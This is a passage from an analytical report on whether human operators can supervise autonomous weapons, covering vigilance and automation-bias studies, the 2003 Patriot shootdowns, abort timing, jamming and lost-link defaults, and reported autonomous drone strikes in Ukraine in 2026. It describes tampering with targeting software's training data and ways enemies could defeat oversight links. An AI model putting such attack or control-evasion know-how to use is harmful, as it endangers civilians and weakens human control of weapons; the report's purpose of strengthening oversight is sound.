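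Varga concludes that the evaluation did not measure how well the system works on people who were not in its training data. Measuring that would require a test set made up only of such people. The system might still work on them, but the near-perfect score is no evidence that it would. A surrendering soldier will almost always be someone who was not in the training data, and will probably be in poor light and perhaps injured.

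Neither ARI nor Varga measured how often a system notices that an input is unfamiliar. ARI argues from past accidents and other people's research, and Varga examined how well a system recognises gestures, which is a different ability. Both give good reasons to distrust a confident score, but neither provides the catch rate and false-alarm rate a commander would need to rely on an alarm. A convincing test would use places, weather, people and objects that were absent from training, and report both rates for each.

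### Deception by the enemy

Weapons face deliberate deception by enemies as well as fog and snow. ARI describes two ways of attacking the software. The enemy may tamper with the training data, for instance so that the program learns to classify a type of civilian vehicle as military, or may alter objects on the ground. In one demonstration, researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign, and an image-recognition program classified it with high confidence as a speed-limit sign.

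Tampering with the training data is especially hard for a supervising operator to detect. The sensors work, the match is strong and the input looks familiar, so the machine appears to be working normally. The operator's best chance is again a separate view of the target. ARI reports the argument that people should stay in or on the loop because they can recognise tricks that fool algorithms. That is plausible for tape on a sign, but only if the operator sees the sign itself and not just the software's label for it.

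Other indicators can also fail. False satellite signals could make a munition report that it is inside its boundary when it has already left. An enemy can also place military equipment among civilian traffic, so that an operator who pauses for every civilian car never attacks. Two sensors that work in different ways are harder to fool together, although smoke may block both a camera and a laser.

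An enemy may want to trigger a warning of an unlawful attack rather than suppress one. Sparrow warns that if a weapon always holds fire when it detects surrender, soldiers could raise their hands whenever it approaches and resume fighting once it has gone. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, which IHL forbids, but proving it may be impossible if the weapon cannot send pictures back. Attacking people who have faked surrender before is also risky, because they may now be surrendering sincerely.

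A soldier who surrenders to an autonomous weapon and later fights again has not necessarily faked the surrender. Sparrow notes that such a weapon probably cannot take prisoners. If no troops are near enough to do so, people who surrendered to the weapon may be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. An armed force that treated their return as proof of deceit might start to ignore real surrenders.

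An enemy could also make the alerts useless by triggering many false ones. Suppose decoys and jamming raise the sensitive system's false-alarm rate from 5% to 50%, while it still catches 90% of the unlawful engagements. The operator now gets about 500 alerts in 1,000 engagements, and fewer than 1% are correct. With H = 20C, the threshold for acting on an alert is 4.8%, so by the formula the operator should ignore them all. The 4.5 unlawful strikes that the system still detects would then go ahead. A commander who expects such interference should tell the operator before launch which alerts to keep acting on and how many false alarms should end the mission.

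## Can operators stay attentive and judge warnings well?

An indicator protects people only if the operator responds to it correctly, and that takes several steps. Suppose the line of family cars turns onto the road while the eight loitering munitions are searching. The operator has to be watching the video feed, notice the cars, understand that the commander had assumed an empty area, decide to pause the munitions, and do it. If the steps are independent and the operator gets each one right 90% of the time, the operator will complete all five 59% of the time.

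Psychologists have studied these steps since the Second World War, mostly with students or military volunteers doing simulated tasks. None of the experiments below used a real autonomous weapon, so they are better evidence of which mistakes to expect than of how often operators would make them in combat.

### Watching and noticing when almost nothing happens

Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, investigated why British radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. In one experiment, 25 servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the men had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that.

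A munition operator has a more interesting screen than a blank dial, but may go through many flights without a genuine warning. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings and colleagues, 2013) tested a task closer to this job. Volunteers spent four hours supervising simulated vehicles that mostly ran themselves and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, the volunteers were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the time and still did well by checking back regularly. That habit works if a vehicle can wait a minute for attention, but a munition that has just found a match can't wait that long.

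Mackworth tested shorter watches as a remedy. When the men alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. On a two-hour munition flight, two operators would take turns in the same way. But the operator taking over won't have seen the last half-hour, so the two should overlap for a few minutes, and they should not switch while a munition is close to a village.

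Even a rested operator tends to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and stop looking sooner.

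Unlawful strikes may be even rarer. The result applies most directly to an operator who searches a video feed by eye for civilians or raised hands. It applies less to an operator who responds to an alarm, because a loud tone is hard to miss, though the operator may still misjudge the alarm.

Trainers can counter this by temporarily making the rare event common. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Airports use a related method, inserting fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see during normal work. An army could do the same in exercises, for instance by adding a simulated column of refugees or a simulated sensor failure to the operator's feed. Doing it during a real attack would be risky, because an operator who knows that some warnings are drills might mistake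 a real one for a drill.

### Losing track of what the weapon is doing

Situational awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People who do a job by hand build this awareness as they work. When a machine takes over, they may see the same information without thinking much about it.

Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects people's ability to take over when it fails in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made route decisions in a simulated driving task. Some decided alone, some chose from a computer's advice, some approved its choices, some could only veto them, and some had no say. Then the computer failed and they had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well than those who had worked by hand, and took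 longer to decide. The loss was smaller for those who had worked with partial automation.

Choosing a road is simpler and calmer than judging a strike, but a supervising operator who suddenly has to intervene is in a similar position. The result suggests giving the operator real work during the flight. For example, the software could prompt the operator to confirm that each part of the search area is still empty before a munition enters it. The operator would then know roughly where the roads and houses are when a warning comes.

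The display matters too, because an operator far from the battlefield sees almost everything through it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that an interface gives effective control only if it is easy to use and operators have enough training. Both are harder to achieve as weapons grow more complex. If the software keeps learning in use, operators also have to relearn what to expect from it.

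### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias can lead an operator to miss a problem the machine doesn't flag, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, half of them with a computer that was supposed to flag important events. The computer missed six events. Students without it responded correctly to these 97% of the time, compared with 59% for students who had it. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

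The first kind of mistake is more dangerous when an operator is on the loop. If the warning system fails to detect half the civilians in a village, an operator without one might have spotted them. Adding alarms can therefore make supervision worse if operators stop looking for themselves.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a decision about killing in a more recent paper, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations about Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran two studies with more than 500 volunteers in a simulated drone mission. The volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they changed it in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

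These people relied mostly on a fading memory, which makes deferring to advice more reasonable than it would be for a trained operator with a live video feed. The robot also waited after giving its advice, whereas an operator on the loop has even less chance to reconsider because the weapon does not wait.

Many designers want the interface to show the reason for a warning or a target match, such as the part of the image that resembles a radar. Experiments on such explanations have had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's answer whether it was right or wrong. Puscas warns that displays meant to make software understandable also add complexity, which can weaken human control.

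People seem to judge a program's advice better when they have to think before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about food with help from a program that was sometimes wrong. Some had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the program's advice, and some had to ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than those who were given the advice with an explanation, though they liked the most effective designs least. Targeting software could similarly require an operator to mark a lorry as military or civilian before it shows its own label. This would add seconds, so it suits the search phase better than the moment before a strike.

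Training with a faulty machine also helps, but only partly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated life-support plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen some wrong diagnoses in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but some participants still followed a false diagnosis. Weapon operators should therefore see the targeting software fail before they have to supervise it, though they may still trust it too much.

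### Distrust after false alarms

Operators can also trust a machine too little. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students matched how often they responded to how often the alarms were genuine, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most alarms.

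This would be disastrous with the sensitive warning system in the earlier example, where only 8.3% of alerts, or about one in twelve, were correct. An operator who responded to one alert in twelve, more or less at random, would stop about 0.4 of the 4.5 unlawful strikes the system had detected, and the rest would go ahead.

Professionals do not always react like this. Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 collision alerts in American air traffic control centres in 2009. Almost half were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to genuine ones and ignored no more of them. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens and quickly check whether an alert makes sense. Weapon operators may behave similarly if they can check a warning against a separate view of the target, which they cannot do if they see only a red light.

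Another remedy is to grade alerts by how likely a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that graded alerts could help people divide their attention between tasks. Graded alerts also let commanders write clearer orders, such as to pause on every strong alert and look at the video on every weak one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Several of these failures occurred together in the two Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the accidents for the Army, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were against friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

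Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards its base, and killed both men on board.

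The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even a minute would have been little use without better information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The battery also hadn't loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the Patriot software used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles.

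Training made the crew less likely to question the symbol. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and that nobody faced discipline.

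According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile themselves, so the accident is better evidence that people accept a machine's classification than that they fail to use a veto. The crew were awake, saw the symbol and made the check available to them, so shorter watches would not have saved the Tornado, though a link to headquarters might have.

The second accident, on 2 April, was the F/A-18 shootdown that followed a tactical director's order to bring the launchers to "ready". An American early-warning aircraft had been tracking the jet as friendly, but Patriot had not linked that report to its own track. According to CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, the director had not monitored the available identification data or examined the track before giving the order.

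CNA thinks that Patriot misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, thinks instead that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor then searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. On either account, the screen showed a missile that wasn't there, and the crew had only seconds to recognize the error.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and calls it hindsight bias, because the crew had done what the Army taught it to do. He had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. The general who asked for his later study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

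The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed to how far friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Crews had instead prepared for a heavy missile attack. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills needed to track all aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles.

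### What the Army changed, and whether it worked

The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army then tested new Patriot software and a larger command post, because two people in a van no longer seemed enough to judge each engagement. Hawley (2007) reports that friendly-fire incidents, and conditions that could cause them, were still far too common in the test. But the test crews had not reached their training goals, so the result doesn't show whether the new design would have helped a well-trained crew.

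Training has since improved. According to Hawley (2017), trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But courses are not much longer, crews often move to other jobs before they become expert, and similar mistakes still happen in tests when events depart from the script. This fits the laboratory finding that people who have seen a machine fail become more careful but are still not reliable.

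After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley concludes that an automated weapon is fully automatic in practice if the crew supervising it lacks adequate training, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay vigilant for long periods. He accepts automatic fire against a salvo of ballistic missiles large enough to overwhelm any crew, but he wants users to learn case by case when they can trust the system.

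Eleven engagements, two of them wrong, are too few to estimate how often supervised weapons go wrong. Patriot crews also have to decide whether an object in the sky is a missile or an aircraft, which is a different judgement from whether a lorry carries refugees. But the accidents are strong evidence that a trained crew with formal control of a weapon can lack the information, time or habits to use that control.

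### What human control of the trigger achieved in Afghanistan

CNA does not think a person should make every final decision, although the Patriot accidents might suggest it. CNA bases this view on its analysis of recent American operations, which found that misidentification caused about half of all civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In these cases soldiers or pilots had decided to attack someone they mistook for an enemy.

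Soldiers can mistake civilians for the attackers they expect to see, even when no machine has suggested it. In May 2011, for example, soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw four people moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Attackers had struck the post every day for a week. The soldiers saw no headscarves and thought one person was carrying a weapon, so their commander approved an attack. The people were children who were cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack killed one girl and wounded four other children.

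CNA concludes that having a person make the final decision does not guarantee a good outcome. It recommends spreading human control across the whole targeting process, so that people have fewer decisions to make under pressure. Starting in 2009, the international force in Afghanistan planned operations more carefully to reduce harm to civilians. For instance, it studied normal daily activity in an area and positioned snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and air strikes less often. It caused fewer civilian casualties, and its missions appeared no less effective.

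This evidence for preparation is encouraging, but the force changed its guidance, training and tactics at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each change helped. CNA also counted the mistakes people made without counting the wrong attacks they prevented by looking again, so we can't tell from its figures whether approval is safer than a veto.

The preparation CNA describes would also help a supervising operator. If the commander knows that farmers drive to market at six every morning, a line of lorries at that hour is a reason to pause the munitions, and perhaps a reason not to launch them until eight. With the munitions already overhead, an operator without that knowledge would have to work out what the lorries were doing.

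### A false intelligence report in 2026

Errors can also occur before anyone activates a weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article from September 2026, describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The case involved decision-support software, which informs people's decisions, not an autonomous weapon.

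According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying.

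The standard format apparently made a weak answer look like ordinary intelligence. People who had never used the chatbot acted on its output, so automation bias spread across the organisation. A commander could activate munitions based on a similar report that an area contains only enemy vehicles. The operator would then watch for departures from an assumption that was already false, and might see nothing unusual.

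Officials caught the mistake because they had access to the original evidence and time to check it. An intelligence report that states which conclusions came from software and links to the evidence behind them would make this checking easier before activation. The operator will seldom have time for such checks during the flight.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

The time available also depends on how many weapons the operator has to watch. A common estimate from research on controlling several robots uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can safely run without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. The estimate is:

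number of machines = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a munition can run for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 munitions. While the first runs unattended, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four, then returns to the first.

This only works if the munitions need attention one after another. Suppose fog disturbs the sensors of all five at once, and each will strike 20 seconds after its warning unless the operator intervenes. The operator finishes checking the first after 15 seconds and is still checking the second when the four unchecked munitions strike. To check all five in time, the commander would need five operators.

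Warnings will also overlap by chance. In the example, each munition needs attention for 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the time. If these periods fall at random, the chance that at least one of the other four needs attention when a warning arrives is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. With three munitions in total, the chance falls to 36%. The estimate of five munitions also assumes the operator never rests, since five times 15 seconds fills the whole 75.

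*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) used a simulation to add waiting times to the estimate of how many drones one operator can supervise. The estimate dropped by up to 67%, mostly because operators needed time to notice that a drone required attention and to understand its situation. It dropped by 36% even when the drones acted by themselves unless the operator objected, as a weapon with a human on the loop does. A similar drop would reduce the number of munitions one operator can supervise from five to about three.

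In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and situational awareness were clearly worse with 16 missiles. The results also suggested that performance suffers once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. Three munitions would keep the operator in the example busy for 60% of the time, and four for 80%, so this rule also suggests a limit of three.

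An army should not use these results to justify giving one operator 12 missiles, or even three munitions. Deciding whether a person in a field is surrendering is a different task from assigning a missile to a new target, and it may take much longer than 15 seconds. If it takes 60 seconds, the basic estimate falls to two per operator. Commanders would have to measure both times for their own weapon, in the kind of place where they plan to use it, and staff for the busiest minute of the flight rather than the average one.

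### Authority to stop

A single control that pauses every munition would avoid much of the queue. An operator who sees five warnings at once could stop all five munitions, then check them one by one. This would also delay some lawful strikes, but usually only for as long as the checks take. It works only if the munitions can wait safely and the order reaches them in time.

Operators will hesitate to use such a control if they need permission or expect blame for a lost target. In February 2010, US helicopters attacked a convoy in Uruzgan province in Afghanistan, causing 23 civilian casualties. CNA reports that imagery analysts had seen children in the video and told the drone crew, but the ground force that had to make the decision never learned of it. The analysts could not speak to the ground force directly.

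After the second Patriot accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries had no more accidents in that campaign, but they also launched no more missiles, and Hawley (2017) notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission. It makes more sense to let any operator stop an attack without asking, even if firing needs approval from above. None of the experiments above tested whether such a rule makes operators intervene sooner. An army could test this in exercises by giving some crews standing permission to pause an attack, requiring others to ask first, and comparing how quickly each group stops the same staged mistakes and how many lawful attacks it interrupts.

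## Can an order to stop reach the weapon in time?

Even an attentive operator who needs nobody's permission to stop an attack can be too late. The last part of a strike may take only seconds, and the operator needs some of them to receive a warning, think about it and send the order to stop.

### The time budget

Suppose one of the eight loitering munitions matches a lorry to its target profile from 1,000 metres away and dives at 50 metres a second. It will hit the lorry in 20 seconds. As the dive begins, the software sends a warning that the match is weak. The operator can prevent the strike only if

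warning + noticing + judging + order + abort < time left before impact.

| Step | Seconds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the operator's screen | 1 | 1 |
| The operator notices it | 5 | 6 |
| The operator judges it | 8 | 14 |
| The order reaches the munition | 2 | 16 |
| The munition breaks off | 1 | 17 |

The munition breaks off with three seconds left, 150 metres short of the lorry. If another munition's warning keeps the operator busy for ten seconds first, the total rises from 17 to 27 seconds, and the munition hits the lorry seven seconds before it could have broken off. These figures are illustrative, and an army would have to measure its own.

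A three-second margin will sometimes be too short, because people take longer on some occasions than on others. Suppose the total averages 17 seconds and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five seconds. The operator would be in time in about 73% of cases. To succeed 95% of the time, the operator would need about 25 seconds, so the munition would have to start its dive from about 1,250 metres away.

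The operator spends 13 of the 17 seconds noticing the warning and making a judgment, so a faster radio would not help much. Rushing the operator would undermine the judgment they are there to provide. If ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds started when the munition found a match, it would run out before the operator in this example had noticed the warning.

Giving the operator more time is more promising. A commander could require the munition to circle for 30 seconds after finding a match. But a lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 500 metres in that time and may reach cover, or a village where the munition can no longer strike it lawfully.

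The munition could also break off by itself whenever its software raises a strong warning, then wait for the operator's decision. Only the one-second abort would then have to fit into the 20 seconds, and breaking off would not need a radio link. But this protects nobody if the software misses the problem, and false alarms would interrupt many lawful strikes.

### Slow searches and fast guns

A nine-hour search by a munition such as the Harpy NG gives the operator more time to intervene only if the warning comes before the munition chooses a target. If the operator sees the line of family cars two kilometres from the search area, driving at 50 kilometres an hour, he or she has nearly two and a half minutes to pause the munitions. Once a munition dives, the operator has the same 20 seconds however long it has been searching.

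Slow weapons therefore suit some proxy indicators better than others. Signs in the surroundings, such as traffic or bad weather, often appear early. A weak profile match cannot appear until the munition has found an object to compare with the profile, and a soldier might raise both hands only after seeing the munition dive.

A ship's close-in gun leaves the operator hardly any time to stop it. Signals travel between the console and the gun by cable almost instantly, but the operator can take longer to notice and judge a problem than the gun takes to fire. Stopping the gun also does not recall rounds already in the air, which take about a second and a half to travel 1.5 kilometres at 1,000 metres a second.

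The crew can still decide earlier whether the automatic mode should be on. If a helicopter is due to land, they can switch the mode off until the helicopter is on deck. Switching it off leaves the ship more exposed to a surprise missile, so it makes most sense when the crew would have other warning of an attack.

Patriot falls between the two. Noticing and judging take 13 seconds in the example. That would fit into the minute that the British inquiry thought the crew had before shooting down the Tornado, but not into Hawley's ten seconds.

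*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for engagements that people cannot follow as they happen. It is modelled on the document in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would study the weapon in simulations that run at a speed people can follow, then decide in advance what it may do. They would slow down a very fast simulated engagement to work through each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol to keep their concentration between the few important events.

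Like most decisions made before launch, a directive covers only situations that somebody thought of. But rehearsing at a different speed could reveal situations that planners would otherwise miss. Devitt also describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that crosses the ocean by itself but switches to remote control when, for instance, it has to avoid a collision. Handing over to a person works well there because ships usually approach one another slowly, whereas a diving munition leaves much less time to hand over control.

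### Breaking off an attack

When the order arrives, the munition needs a safe way to abort its attack. It could climb away and resume circling, steer towards empty ground, disarm its warhead or detonate in the air.

Climbing away is usually best because it harms nobody and the munition can attack again, but the munition must be high enough to do it. In the example, it needs one second, or 50 metres of its dive, to climb away. Steering away works only if the munition has somewhere empty to go, which is hard to find in a town. A disarmed munition still hits the ground at high speed and leaves explosives behind, and one that explodes in the air may scatter fragments over the people the order was meant to protect.

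The munition also has fewer options as the dive goes on. With ten seconds left, it may be able to do any of these things, but with half a second left it may only be able to disarm. The commander should therefore rank the options before launch, so that an operator with a few seconds left doesn't have to choose among them. One stop button could trigger the safest option still available.

### Jamming, distance and numbers

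A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the munition's receiver uses, and the order gets lost in the noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator is ten kilometres from the munition and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre away, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the order. At launch, the munition is close to the operator and far from the jammer, so the order arrives stronger than the noise. A munition therefore tends to lose its link to the operator as it approaches the enemy, where it is also most likely to find a target.

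An order to stop may get through even after the live video has failed. Video needs a lot of data, but the order can be a very short message, which the transmitter can repeat many times over many frequencies. An operator without video can no longer judge a target but can still pause the attack, and it makes sense for the commander's orders to require a pause if civilians may be nearby. The message needs a secret code, because otherwise the enemy could send it.

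Distance causes little delay. Even through a satellite almost 36,000 kilometres above the equator, the video takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and the order takes about as long to reach the weapon. Obstacles are a bigger problem. Many drone radios need a clear line between transmitter and receiver, so a munition that dives behind a ridge or a block of flats may lose contact in the seconds when the operator most needs it. A second drone overhead can relay the signal, although the enemy can jam that drone or shoot it down.

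Large numbers of weapons strain the link as well as the operator's attention. If the eight munitions share a channel and take turns transmitting for one second each, a warning may wait up to seven seconds for its munition's turn. The operator has only three seconds to spare, so about half the warnings would come too late.

An order to stop is also less likely to reach every munition as their number grows. If each has a 95% chance of receiving the order and the failures are independent, the chance that all eight receive it is about 66%. For fifty munitions, it is about 8%. A jammer could also block the order to all of them at once. Each munition should therefore confirm that it has received the order, so the operator knows which ones are still searching for targets.

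### What the weapon does when the link fails

The lost-link default is what the weapon does when it can no longer communicate with its operator. There are four basic choices.

| Default | What the weapon does | Effect on civilians | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Searches and strikes within the limits set before launch | Nobody can stop a strike if conditions change | Very low, since jamming does not stop the attack |
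| Hold | Stays in the air but does not strike until the link returns | Good protection until the fuel runs low | Targets escape, and the enemy has longer to shoot the weapon down |
| Return | Flies back to a chosen place | Good protection if the route and landing place are safe | The attack fails, and the enemy may follow the weapon to its crew |
| Self-neutralise | Disarms or destroys itself | No more strikes, but debris or unexploded parts can injure people | The army loses the weapon, and the enemy may recover it |

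When a munition loses contact with its operator, holding, returning or self-neutralising protects civilians much better than continuing, but each gives the enemy a reason to jam. A single transmitter can defeat eight munitions if they destroy themselves whenever they lose contact. If they continue instead, jamming leaves them searching for targets without supervision.

If a munition near civilians loses its link, the best default is probably for it to break off any dive and hold for a few minutes in case the link returns. If the link does not return, the munition would fly home, or to empty ground that the commander chose beforehand, and disarm itself. This requires navigation that works under jamming, because the enemy may interfere with satellite signals as well. Continuing without a link is easier to defend for a weapon that hunts submarines in open water.

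The commander also has to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. If the munition waits 30 seconds before applying its default, it can find a target and complete a 20-second dive while the operator believes it is still under supervision. If it waits only half a second, every brief interruption ends an attack.

One solution is for permission to strike to expire unless the operator's station keeps renewing it. The station would send a short signal every second, and the munition would strike only if it had received one in the last three seconds. If jamming began during a dive, the munition would break off within about three seconds of the last signal, unless it hit the target first. The human would still be on the loop, but a failed link would prevent strikes instead of leaving the operator unable to stop them.

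In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) reads American policy as a mixture of these defaults. A weapon that cannot complete its mission within its limits must get new guidance from an operator before it changes the mission. If it cannot get any, it must return to base or destroy itself. On a close reading, this rule applies only to weapons that need new instructions, and not every weapon with a broken link needs them. A munition that loses contact and then finds a matching radar inside its permitted area may still be able to strike it.

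Even so, Deveraux sees the rule as an extra burden for units that expect poor communications. The monograph also suggests that planners use a checklist that includes how long a weapon may operate without human contact. Such a limit would be a compromise between letting the weapon continue and stopping it. In the earlier example of civilians moving into an empty search area, a ten-minute limit would keep the risk at 5%, compared with 46% over two hours.

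### The drone test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker said that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. According to *Line Crossed?* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of a *New Scientist* report, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut in a one-off test, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers reportedly died.

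Small Wars Journal's later article *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The drones reportedly entered a "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who may have a commercial interest in what people believe drones can do. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

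If this account is right, nobody could have called off a strike once the drones had cut the link. The last chance to intervene was before someone switched on the autonomous mode. The drones went silent as part of the test, not because enemy jamming forced them to. In terms of the time budget, how quickly an operator noticed or judged anything would make no difference, because the order to stop could never arrive.

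Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. The quote describes a weapon that makes no exception for people who are wounded or trying to surrender. It is not known whether anyone near Bakhmut was wounded or trying to surrender.

When a drone attacks under jamming with no input from a pilot, it may leave no operator's log and no video, which makes it hard to verify what the drone detected or targeted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that verification becomes impossible, even afterwards. That overstates the problem, because a drone can store its own recordings and investigators sometimes recover the wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.

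### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports the findings of a *New York Times* investigation. Operators had sent the drone to the station, where its software was supposed to select the final target. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

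Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists why Ukrainian experts think the drones were fully autonomous. They carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the drones. One was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain images that helped the drone stay on course and the code that showed what it had been trained to attack.

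The missing antennas are the most important evidence on whether anyone could have intervened, because a drone needs an antenna to receive a stop order by radio. Radio silence alone would not prove that the drone could not receive orders, since a drone can receive without transmitting. If the investigators are right, the Russian crew had no way to send a stop order and no video that might have shown them a reason to send one.

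The findings come from one side of the war, from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was its Jetson Orin, a civilian computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. This supports the claim that the drones could process images on board, but does not by itself prove that no operator was involved.

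A link might not have saved the three people. If the first sign of trouble was the drone's approach to the building, an operator who needed 17 seconds would probably have been too late. An operator with a live picture might have seen people near the station earlier and broken off the attack. However, the crew had already chosen a civilian petrol station as the destination, and if that decision was unlawful from the start, a supervising operator would not have corrected it.

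People could still have intervened between attacks. The Russians launched the drones in waves, so they could have held back the next wave if they had learned that an earlier drone had killed civilians. But the drones sent nothing back, so the crews would have had to learn of the deaths from other surveillance or the news.

According to Meduza, some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. They were not necessarily designed to do this, but an army takes the same risk if its munitions disarm themselves and land in enemy territory. Encryption would reduce that risk, so the risk is a poor excuse for leaving out a self-neutralising mechanism.

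### Keeping a tether or accepting independence

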